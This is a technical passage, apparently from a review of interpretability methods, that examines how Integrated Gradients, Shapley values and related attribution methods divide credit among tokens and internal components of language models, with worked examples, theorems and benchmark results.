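Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first part by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. This excludes the path that goes around the square. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, the new axiom again leaves only averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a steep linear function to F so that the total never falls, applies Friedman's theorem, and uses linearity to subtract the added part.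 It covers functions with a continuous gradient, and an extension covers networks with ReLUs under a condition on where the paths meet the network's non-differentiable points. It is still unknown whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is some kind of path method.

The new axiom is reasonable for inputs, but it would exclude some useful methods for internal parts of a network. As the input moves along a straight line, an internal neuron's activation may rise and then fall. Conductance, an extension of IG that divides the output among neurons, therefore often follows a non-monotone path.

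For the second part, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which says that the scores should not depend on units. If a feature is a temperature, converting the model and its inputs from Fahrenheit to Celsius should leave every score unchanged. This forces a method to use a path of the same shape for every input and baseline, so it can no longer be straight in some cases and curved in others. The paper proves four sets of conditions that only IG satisfies:

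| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (and non-decreasing positivity if the network has ReLUs) |
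| All methods with a baseline, for functions that equal their Taylor series | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity |

Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity compares two features, possibly in different models. If the output's slope in the first feature is at least as large as its slope in the second everywhere between baseline and input, the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as high as the second's. The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents, so for x₁³x₂, x₁ gets three quarters and x₂ gets one quarter. The continuity condition extends this rule to other functions through their Taylor series, which are sums of such products.

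These proofs are sound, but people can still disagree about the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. They also doubt that any single attribution method is best, because cost-sharing researchers have proved that no method can have every desirable property.

### The argument from coordinates

Affine scale invariance concerns changes to one axis at a time. Another argument for the straight path, developed for attribution between a network's internal layers, concerns changes that mix the axes. The vectors in these layers have no natural axes, so we can choose one axis, u, that points from the baseline to the actual vector, and make the others perpendicular to it. The actual vector then differs from the baseline only along u, so by this argument, u should receive all the credit.

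The straight path meets this requirement because it never moves along the other axes. To see why other monotone paths fail, take two dimensions, call the perpendicular axis v, and consider the function

F = u × exp(−v²)

Suppose that u goes from 0 to 1 and that v is 0 at both ends, so the output rises by 1. The credit for u is the integral of exp(−v²) as u goes from 0 to 1. On a path that leaves the straight line, exp(−v²) is below 1 for part of the way, so u gets less than 1 and, by completeness, v gets the rest. Averaging the scores over several such paths does not help, because v's score is positive on every one.

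This argument relies on Friedman's theorem to exclude everything except averages of monotone paths, so it also requires non-decreasing positivity. It is weaker for tokens than for the entries of a single vector, because the tokens of a prompt are already separate and there is no obvious reason to mix the axes of "dog" with those of "stop". If we rotate the axes only within each token's embedding, the argument shows that each embedding must move in a straight line, but not that they must all move at the same speed. A path that moves "dog" all the way to its real embedding before "stop" starts to move would also meet the requirement.

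A more basic objection is that completeness is not worth demanding, because no sensible method can satisfy it and the gradient near the baseline should not affect a score anyway. Defenders of IG reply that scores need some normalisation, and that numbers without a fixed total would hardly count as attributions. This is a good reply if the aim is to divide up a total. But someone who wants to know what happens when a word changes may not need the total, because the effects of separate changes need not add up to it.

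### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that scores from complete and linear methods can fail to answer common questions about how a model's output changes when one feature changes by a limited amount and the others stay fixed. Their theorem covers IG and SHAP, a widely used method that estimates Shapley values. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the chance of approval, a task called recourse. A hospital may want to know whether an X-ray model responds to a watermark, which it should ignore.

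The theorem makes two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. First, the feature can vary around its actual value, and the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

The proof uses functions without interactions, in which the output is a sum of separate functions fⱼ(xⱼ), one for each feature. For these functions, linearity and completeness together fix the score of feature j at

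fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

The score depends on the function's values at the input and the baseline, and on nothing in between. The function is therefore free to do anything near the input. Here are two models of one feature, with straight lines between the points shown:

| Value of the feature | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |
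| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The feature's score is 1 − 1 = 0 in both models. But near the input, raising the feature increases model A's output and decreases model B's. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which model they have, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Changing the output at the baseline from 1 to 1 − s, and redrawing the line from there to 0.8, would make both scores equal to s, so any score is compatible with either behaviour.

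Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on tests. Suppose a user uses the scores to decide whether raising the feature increases or decreases the output. The test has two success rates, the probability of a correct answer when the output increases and the probability of a correct answer when it decreases, each calculated for the model of that kind on which the test does worst. Tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "increases" gives 1 and 0, so the rates add up to 1 in either case. The theorem is that no test based only on the scores of a complete and linear method can achieve a higher sum.

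"No better than random guessing" therefore describes what the scores can guarantee across a whole class of models, and doesn't mean that they are wrong half the time for a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues do have a result about average performance. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at the input at least a quarter of the time with certain baselines.

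The plain gradient does better than IG at showing whether the output responds to small changes in a feature, and it is always right if the changes are small enough. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, which correctly shows that a small change in x has no effect. IG's score of 1 does not show this.

### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem also arises in trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one of credit applications) and three of images, and computed scores for 20 test examples per network. To get the correct answers, they varied one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the scores predicted the better direction for recourse and identified the features the model responded to most.

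IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular data, simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better. On the images, all the methods were close to random guessing, so those results are not evidence against complete methods in particular. IG generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero, but the researchers point out that a user could not have known this in advance.

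They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For instance, to check whether a model responds to a watermark, one can vary the watermark's pixels at random and see whether the output changes. If the model's slope has a known upper limit, an effect of a given size must cover some minimum part of the range, so enough random trials will probably find it. For ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1 per cent change in output more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes this impractical for whole embeddings. A question about a few specific words takes much less computation, because the user can replace those words and run the model again.

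Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory does not rule out that training might produce models in which the scores are more informative than in the worst case. Their experiments found little sign of this, but they used small networks and no language models, so language models need separate tests. The theorem also covers only changes that stop short of the baseline. Moving a feature all the way to its baseline value is a form of ablation, and the score exactly equals the effect of that ablation if the features do not interact.

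### A correct total and a correct division

Completeness requires only that the scores sum to the change in output. A rule that gave the whole change to the first token of every prompt would be complete. The linearity and dummy axioms exclude that rule and determine each feature's score when the features' effects add, but when features interact, the scores depend on the integration path. Justifying the straight path requires further axioms, such as affine scale invariance, which a user may not find convincing.

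Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output therefore only checks whether enough steps were used, not whether the right tokens received the credit. The path that laps the square would pass this check perfectly, even though it gives scores of −1 and 2 to two features that play identical parts in the function.

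## How non-linear functions divide credit between tokens

Small functions show how IG divides credit between interacting tokens, because we can calculate each token's score exactly and compare it with the effect of removing that token.

The examples below use functions that take one number per token, and IG on a language model can be described the same way. With a zero baseline, IG multiplies every token's embedding by a strength that rises from 0 to 1, so the target is a function of these strengths, with one per token. By the chain rule, a token's IG score is the same whether we calculate it from that function or from the entries of its embedding. In the examples, the baseline is also zero, and removing a token sets its number to 0. We call the resulting drop in output the token's removal effect.

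### Four functions

Take a model that scores sentiment, and a two-word review, "not good". Let n stand for "not" and g for "good", both equal to 1, and let the output be

f = g − 2ng

"Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, and the two together score −1. Along the path, g and n both equal α, so the gradient is 1 − 2α for g and −2α for n. These gradients average 0 and −1, which are also the IG scores. "Good" gets no credit, even though removing it changes the output from −1 to 0.

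"Good" scores 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel. In the first half of the path, where "not" is still weak, "good" raises the output and gains 0.25. In the second half, it lowers the output and loses 0.25. Someone who saw only the final score might conclude that the model had ignored "good".

Next, suppose that the output needs both tokens but is curved much more sharply in one of them:

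f = ab⁹

Along the path, the gradient for a is b⁹ = α⁹, which averages 0.1, and the gradient for b is 9ab⁸ = 9α⁹, which averages 0.9. IG therefore gives b nine times as much credit as a, even though removing either token reduces the output at (1, 1) from 1 to 0.

Redundant tokens cause the opposite mismatch. A review might contain both "superb" and "excellent", either of which is enough to make the model certain:

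f = min(1, a + b)

At (1, 1), both gradients are 1 until the sum reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that, so each token gets 0.5. Removing either token alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. Removing both lowers it to 0. If b were 3 instead of 1, the sum would reach 1 a quarter of the way along, and IG would give a 0.25 and b 0.75, even though either token could produce the full output by itself.

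The last function is min(a, b), a bottleneck. At the input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to a, because a is the smaller number along the whole path (α, 3α), so the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b. Yet removing either token would bring the output to 0. The division is also unstable, since changing the input from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99) moves all the credit from a to b but barely changes the output.

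### Shapley values

Shapley values average each token's effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. They use only inputs in which each token is fully present or fully absent, so they split the bottleneck equally. If a comes first, the output stays at 0 until b is added, so b gets 1 and a gets 0. If b comes first, the credit is reversed. Each token therefore averages 0.5.

With more tokens, many orders share the same set of earlier arrivals, so the average can run over sets instead:

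Shapleyᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S and i) − F(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of tokens that excludes i, |S| is its size, and F(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. An exact calculation for 20 tokens needs about a million runs of the model, so practical methods such as SHAP use samples, but they are still slow. When Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) timed several methods on text classifiers in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, SHAP with 5,000 samples took 11.56 seconds per text, while IG took 0.02 seconds.

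The four functions give these results, with the scores in the order in which the first column names the tokens:

| Function and input | Output | Removal effects | IG | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g − 2ng, with n = 1 and g = 1 | −1 | −2, −1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| ab⁹, with a = 1 and b = 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| min(1, a + b), with a = 1 and b = 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
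| min(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 3 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Shapley values differ from the removal effects in all four rows, so the mismatch is not peculiar to IG.

### The rule for dividing an interaction

To see where the three columns come from, it helps to separate what each token does alone from what the tokens do together. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call the joint part a synergy. For two tokens it is

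synergy = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

This gives −2 for the negation, 1 for the product, −1 for the redundant pair and 1 for the bottleneck. For a larger group, the synergy is the group's effect minus the synergies of all the smaller groups within it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for a fixed baseline, any function splits into synergies in exactly one way.

A token's removal effect includes the full value of every synergy it belongs to, because the synergy disappears when any member is removed. The removal effects of a pair therefore count its synergy twice. Each of the redundant tokens contributes 1 alone, but their synergy is −1, so each has a removal effect of 0. Shapley values split each synergy equally among its members. IG also divides each synergy among its members, but the shares depend on the function's shape between the baseline and the input.

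Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the rule that IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. Take F = x₁ᵖx₂ᵠ with a zero baseline. At position α on the path, x₁ earns credit at the rate

x₁ × p(αx₁)ᵖ⁻¹(αx₂)ᵠ = p αᵖ⁺ᵠ⁻¹ x₁ᵖx₂ᵠ

For the function x₁^p · x₂^q, integrating from 0 to 1 gives x₁ a share of p/(p + q) of the output and x₂ a share of q/(p + q). These shares don't depend on the sizes of the inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), where the output is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values give half of it to each input, while IG gives 100/101 of it to x₁. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split unsophisticated because it ignores a known difference in how the inputs enter the function.

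The same principle applies to functions that are not products of powers. At each small step along the path, IG credits each token with its own movement multiplied by the gradient with respect to that token. A token's share of an interaction therefore depends on how steeply the output changes with that token along the path, and on how far the token moves. In the bottleneck, the gradient with respect to b is zero at every point on the path, so b gets no credit.

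This rule makes sense when inputs can take partial amounts. If a and b were quantities of two ingredients, raising b by 1 per cent would increase ab⁹ by about 9 per cent, while raising a by 1 per cent would increase it by only 1 per cent, which would be useful to know when deciding where to spend a little more. But a token in a prompt is either present or absent. The functions ab and ab⁹ give the same output for all four combinations of present and absent tokens, so they are identical on every possible text. Shapley values are the same for both functions, whereas IG gives each token 0.5 for ab, but gives a 0.1 and b 0.9 for ab⁹. IG's answers differ only because it also uses fractional values of a and b, which no text can produce.

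A short, steep stretch of the path can strongly affect the scores. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution on molecules, describes a molecule in which IG gave an atom outside the relevant motif (a pattern of atoms) more credit than two atoms inside it. The outside atom's gradient spiked when all the features had about 96 per cent of their real values, and peaked at about 98 per cent. The researchers traced the spike to the network's decision boundary. This is a single example and doesn't involve text, but it shows the mechanism in a network instead of a formula.

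### Transformers and additive models

An additive model assigns each token a weight, which may depend on the token's position, and adds the weights to a constant. There are no synergies between its tokens, so IG, Shapley values and removal effects all agree. Leemann and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer cannot be additive unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token.

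Their proof uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". Every copy has the same embedding, so an attention head gives each of k copies a weight of 1/k. The head averages k identical vectors, which gives the same vector whatever k is. The residual stream at the prediction position also starts from that embedding. The same argument applies at every layer, so the model's output is the same for one copy as for ten, however many layers it has. An additive model adds the word's weight for each extra copy, so it can match this only if "perfect" has zero weight in every position after the first. In effect, the repeated words are redundant in the same way as "superb" and "excellent".

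The main simplification is that the model in the proof has no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in a real transformer. With them, a network could in principle recover the number of copies. Leemann and colleagues reply that its feed-forward blocks would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that the number of texts grows exponentially with length. This reply is plausible but unproven. A fixed token at the start of the text would also undermine the proof, because the token's share of the attention would shrink as the text grew, revealing the length.

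To see whether real architectures behave the same way, the researchers made a dataset from ten words with fixed weights, in which the sum of the weights set the log odds of a positive label. They trained several models on it and then gave them texts that repeated "perfect". A plain two-layer network's output correctly rose with each copy, while the outputs of transformers, including BERT and GPT-2 with their positional embeddings, stayed almost constant. Estimated Shapley values for "perfect", whose true weight was 1.5, were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Long repetitions of one word would hardly ever occur in the training data, so the test partly measures how the models extrapolate, although the plain network's output still rose correctly on the same texts.

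The theorem excludes exact additivity over all texts. It leaves open how well one score per token can approximate a transformer's behaviour near a particular text. Leemann and colleagues tested this by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using the scores to predict the change in output. Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores, a value v and an importance s, and predicts the weighted average

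output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A word such as "the" can then have a positive value but so little importance that any other word overrides it. In a comparison that included IG and SHAP, SLALOM's squared error was up to 70 per cent lower than that of the best competing method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The comparison somewhat favoured SLALOM, because the researchers had fitted the version they tested to the model's outputs on texts with randomly removed tokens.

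SLALOM still cannot represent negation, even with two scores per token. Its output is a weighted average of the token values, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest. It therefore cannot reproduce the "not good" function, where "not" scores 0 and "good" scores 1 alone, but the two score −1 together. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

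### Scoring pairs of tokens

Interaction methods score groups of tokens, usually pairs, as well as single tokens. For "not good", the Shapley–Taylor index, an extension of Shapley values, gives "good" a score of 1, "not" 0 and the pair −2. These scores add up to the output of −1. They show that "good" is positive by itself and that "not" reverses it. IG gives "good" 0 and "not" −1, which doesn't show either fact.

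Integrated Hessians, the corresponding extension of IG, applies IG to IG's own scores. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that it credits single tokens with part of an effect that exists only when the tokens are together. By their formula, it divides the output of ab⁹ into 0.01 for a, 0.81 for b and only 0.18 for the pair, although b has no effect without a. They propose a corrected version that assigns single and pairwise effects directly and uses Integrated Hessians only for larger groups.

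Such methods are hard to test on a language model because nobody knows which interactions it has learned. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) instead trained small networks to recognise artificial languages with 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers know the rules of these languages, and a network that makes no mistakes has very probably learned them. In the first language, a string is valid if its first two symbols match, so only that pair should interact. In the second, strings consist of two kinds of nested brackets, and each opening bracket should interact with the bracket that closes it.

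They scored each method by how highly it ranked the true partner among all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the partner always came first, and random rankings score about 0.5. The baselines included zero embeddings, samples of valid strings and, for the brackets, the same string with the two bracket types swapped:

| Method | Matching symbols, zero | Matching symbols, valid strings | Brackets, zero | Brackets, swapped types |
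|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both tokens | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Archipelago groups tokens that interact, then measures the output when only one group is present. With zero embeddings as the baseline, no method in the table found the right pair reliably, and some did worse than chance. Several were perfect with a well-chosen baseline, but the best baseline differed between methods. When the researchers sampled invalid strings as baselines for the matching-symbols language, Archipelago rose to 1.00 and Integrated Hessians fell to 0.31. Swapping brackets also requires knowing the language's structure in advance, and natural language has no obvious equivalent.

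These results did not carry over to a larger model. Jumelet and Zuidema tested a version of the transformer RoBERTa trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. The zero baseline, which had done badly on the artificial languages, produced some of the highest scores, including 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index. Integrated Hessians scored 0.58. The model may not rely on grammatical dependencies in the way this test requires, so it is unclear whether low scores reflect the methods or the model.

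Measuring interactions between pairs of tokens also takes a lot of computation. A prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and the number of model runs needed for an exact Shapley interaction index doubles with each extra token. Jumelet and Zuidema limited their English sentences to 14 tokens for this reason. Pairwise scores also leave out effects that depend on three or more words together.

### When the difference from ablation is not an error

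A defender of IG can accept all these examples and reply that IG and ablation measure different things. Ablation measures the effect of removing one word from an otherwise complete prompt. IG takes the change in the model's output from an empty prompt to the complete one and divides it among the tokens. The methods differ only in how they treat the other tokens. If those stay at their real embeddings while one token moves along the path, completeness makes that token's IG score equal to the effect of removing it.

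This choice changes the attributions in language models. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no definite meaning until the user specifies the question, including which inputs stay fixed. Nguyen applied IG to answers from OLMoE, an open language model, on 120 factual questions. In one version, the words the model had already written moved along the path with the prompt, and in the other they stayed fixed. The two versions' rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56 per cent on average.

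The defence is strongest for redundant words. Removing one word at a time gives "superb" and "excellent" zero credit each, although together they account for the entire output. IG gives each word 0.5, which is reasonable if the user wants to divide a total and the baseline represents an absence of input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that a model may have no such baseline, in which case methods of this kind may be unsuitable.

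A third condition is that the points between the baseline and the input should have a meaningful interpretation. In cost sharing, where the method originated, every point on the path is a smaller version of the same project. A prompt with all its words at half strength has no such interpretation. IG's path consists almost entirely of unnatural inputs, though defenders of IG sometimes object to ablation for creating them.

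The defence fails when someone uses the scores to predict the effect of an edit. Deleting "good" may change the output even though its score is 0, and deleting a may eliminate the output even though its score is only 0.1. The scores also can't establish that a word was necessary or that the model ignored it.

A ranking can still be useful when the scores are poor estimates of what removing each token would do. In Nguyen's experiment, removing tokens in order of their IG scores did better than removing them in random order for 91 per cent of the predicted tokens, and restoring them in that order did better for 78 per cent. Random order is a low standard, though, and a ranking could beat it while placing a word like "good" in the wrong half of the list.

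## Concepts that are not stored as one direction

The errors described so far come from the shape of the function that a model computes. Others come from assuming that each concept has one direction and can therefore have one score. In the strict form of this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector h is a sum

h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

where each dₖ is the fixed direction of one concept and cₖ is the amount of that concept. If the next step computes a weighted sum w · h, concept k contributes cₖ(w · dₖ) to it. A concept that occupies two or more dimensions has no single coefficient, so a score for any one direction covers only part of it.

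### Circles for days, months and numbers

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends the hypothesis to features with several dimensions. It tests for these features using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With this test, the paper identifies circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to count forward from a given day or month.

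Language models represent numbers in a similar way, using several circles called Fourier features. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the angle 2πn/T. A period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a period of 10 gives the last digit. The numbers 14 and 24 share a point on the circle with period 10 but not on one with period 20. Adding a direction along which the number steadily increases turns a circle into a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark described numbers in language models this way in 2025.

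A circle in the activations does not prove that the model calculates with it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The activations for the month names form a circle, but they found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August by six steps.

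To test this, they copied part of the activation from one prompt into another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the opposite direction made it complete an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. In 63 per cent of the cases where the model had answered a question about months incorrectly, copying showed that it had still computed the right sum.

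The addition takes place in layer 18 and uses Fourier features with periods that suit base-10 arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than a period of 12. It relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer's feed-forward block, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. At the position where the model writes its answer, a circle of months or days appears only in layers 22 to 25. Scores for directions in a month circle would therefore be a poor guide to the calculation in layer 18.

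Feucht and colleagues studied a slightly different model from the ones in the 2024 paper, so both results could be right. Further training does not seem to replace the base-10 code. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answers all the month questions correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but only 36.3 per cent of them when sums go up to 96. Fine-tuning on the task sharpened the model's existing base-10 circles.

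### The gaps between the days

Fitting a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week also does not prove that the points between them mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by moving an activation around such a curve in equal steps at layer 2 and recording the effects later in the network.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the output changed little near each weekday but rapidly between weekdays. These stable regions extended beyond the curve like the spokes of a wheel. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, produced a smoother change, so the abruptness depends partly on which layer the researchers steer.

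The 2024 paper reported that the circles reflect continuous time, in which case points between two weekdays would represent times between them. Gupta and colleagues found that adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Steering an activation along the curve had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

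When a prompt left the day uncertain, the activation moved mainly along a spoke, which suggests that its distance from the centre also carries information. Codes based on length would create a different problem for IG. Suppose a vector of length 1 means "cat" and a vector of length 2 in the same direction means "dog". The straight path from zero to "dog" passes through "cat", so the score for "dog" would include gradients from the point that means "cat".

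### A worked example with an angle

Suppose that a layer stores a concept as an angle t, with activations x = cos t and y = sin t, and that the output is

F = 2xy = 2 cos t sin t

With a zero baseline, the path is (α cos t, α sin t). The gradient for x is 2α sin t, which averages to sin t over the path. Multiplying by the change in x, which is cos t, gives x a score of cos t sin t. By the same calculation, y gets the same score, and the two scores add up to F.

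Each score averages 0 over all angles. Someone averaging the scores over many prompts might conclude that neither coordinate mattered, although the angle completely determines the output. The individual scores are still complete, because the output also averages 0. Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation and gives each coordinate 1/π, or about 0.32. But at t = 0 both scores are 0 even for a single prompt, although this is one of the angles where a small rotation changes the output most.

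The scores also depend on the choice of axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. In these coordinates the same function is F = u² − v², and IG gives u² to u and −v² to v:

| Angle t | Output | Score of x | Score of y | Score of u | Score of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 45° | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
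| 135° | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Average over all angles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both coordinates appear unimportant on average with the original axes, but with the new ones u appears to support the output and v to oppose it, even though the model has not changed. The plane's total score is the same either way, so it is safer to score the plane as a whole. For the same reason, a token's total score does not depend on the axes, so this problem affects scores for internal components more than scores for words.

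### Straight lines across the circle

IG's baseline can also be another value of the concept, such as the activation from a prompt that names a different day. The path then cuts across the circle, as in the earlier example of Monday and Thursday. If the circle has radius 1 and the points are separated by an angle d, the midpoint of the path lies cos(d/2) from the centre. For seven equally spaced days, this distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two steps apart and 0.22 for days three steps apart. A path between opposite points goes through the centre, where the vector has no angle.

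The path changes the scores but not their total. In the example above, the output is 0 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are a quarter of the circle apart. With the first point as the baseline and the second as the input, a straight path gives x a score of −1 and y a score of 1, while a path along the arc gives −1.57 and 1.57.

If weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, the arcs between them contain no meaningful values, even though every point on the circle has an angle. Having IG follow the circle would therefore not keep its path on meaningful values. Their results suggest that any route between two days crosses sensitive regions that ordinary text does not reach, and gradients from those regions could dominate the IG scores. This is an inference, because they tested movement along the arcs but did not compute IG scores or test straight lines across the circle.

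### Scoring neurons, heads and dictionary features

To apply IG to an internal component, researchers usually compare the real prompt x with a counterfactual prompt x′, which is similar but has a different answer. For a neuron with activation v, the score is

score of v = (v(x) − v(x′)) × average of ∂F/∂v along the path

An attention head outputs a vector, so its score is the sum of the products for all its entries. A dictionary feature is a single coefficient, which IG can score like a neuron. Dictionaries don't reproduce activations perfectly, so the remaining error needs its own score.

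One way to build the path is to set the neuron to values between v(x′) and v(x) while the rest of the model runs normally. If the path varies only one neuron, the exact integral equals the effect of replacing that neuron's activation, for the same reason that IG matches ablation when the path varies only one token. The other way is to interpolate between the embeddings of the two prompts and let the neuron's activation change as a result.

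On the second kind of path, a neuron's activation can rise and then fall. Suppose it goes from 0 to 1 while the gradient is 2, then back to 0 while the gradient is 1. Conductance multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step and adds the results, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. A common shortcut multiplies the average gradient by the overall change in activation, which is 0, so it gives a score of 0. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calls the shortcut mathematically incorrect but reports that the two versions mostly agree in its tests.

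The non-linear function in a feed-forward block acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons more natural axes than the individual entries of the block's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". When they scored components with IG, the sets needed to reproduce the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller for neurons than for output entries. They suggest that this is because neurons are the natural axes.

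Even with natural axes, a concept can be spread across several neurons. The 28 addition neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a particular period. The score of a single neuron in a group measures its part in the calculation, so scoring the sum requires considering the neurons together.

### Tests on arithmetic and grammar

*Matryoshka Attribution* tests how well several methods rank components, using tasks that include the four from Feucht and colleagues. Its main measure, CPR, works as follows:

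1. Rank the components by their scores.
2. Run the model on the real prompt, keeping the top-ranked components and replacing the others' activations with those from the counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure the difference between the logits of the two prompts' answers. Rescale it so that 0 is the result with everything replaced and 1 is the result with nothing replaced.
4. Repeat this while keeping from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the components, and take the area under the resulting curve.

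A higher CPR is better. It can exceed 1, because removing components that oppose the correct answer can raise the logit difference above its normal level. For whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Method | Addition | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, 10 steps | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Input times gradient | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
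| Random order | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.26 |

Input times gradient did worse than a random order on all four tasks. If keeping half the components or fewer had no effect, the rise from 0 to 1 over the second half of the curve would still give a CPR of about 0.25. A score of 0.14 therefore means keeping some of the top-ranked sets pushed the output further towards the wrong answer than replacing everything did.

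Other results in the same paper suggest that the circular codes for months, days and numbers are not the reason input times gradient fails on the arithmetic tasks. It also failed on a task that asks which of two people in a sentence receives something, where its CPR was between 0.25 and 0.32 on four models, compared with 1.37 to 1.59 for IG. On subject–verb agreement, the two methods were almost equal, both scoring 1.10 or more. The four arithmetic tasks also share the same addition neurons, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

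The failure also depends on the size of the components. When the researchers scored individual neurons on the arithmetic tasks, input times gradient had a CPR of 1.00 to 1.60, slightly better than IG's 0.99 to 1.41. IG still scored higher on compactness (0.49 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 to 0.38), which measures how often the correct answer beats the counterfactual one and gives more weight to small sets.

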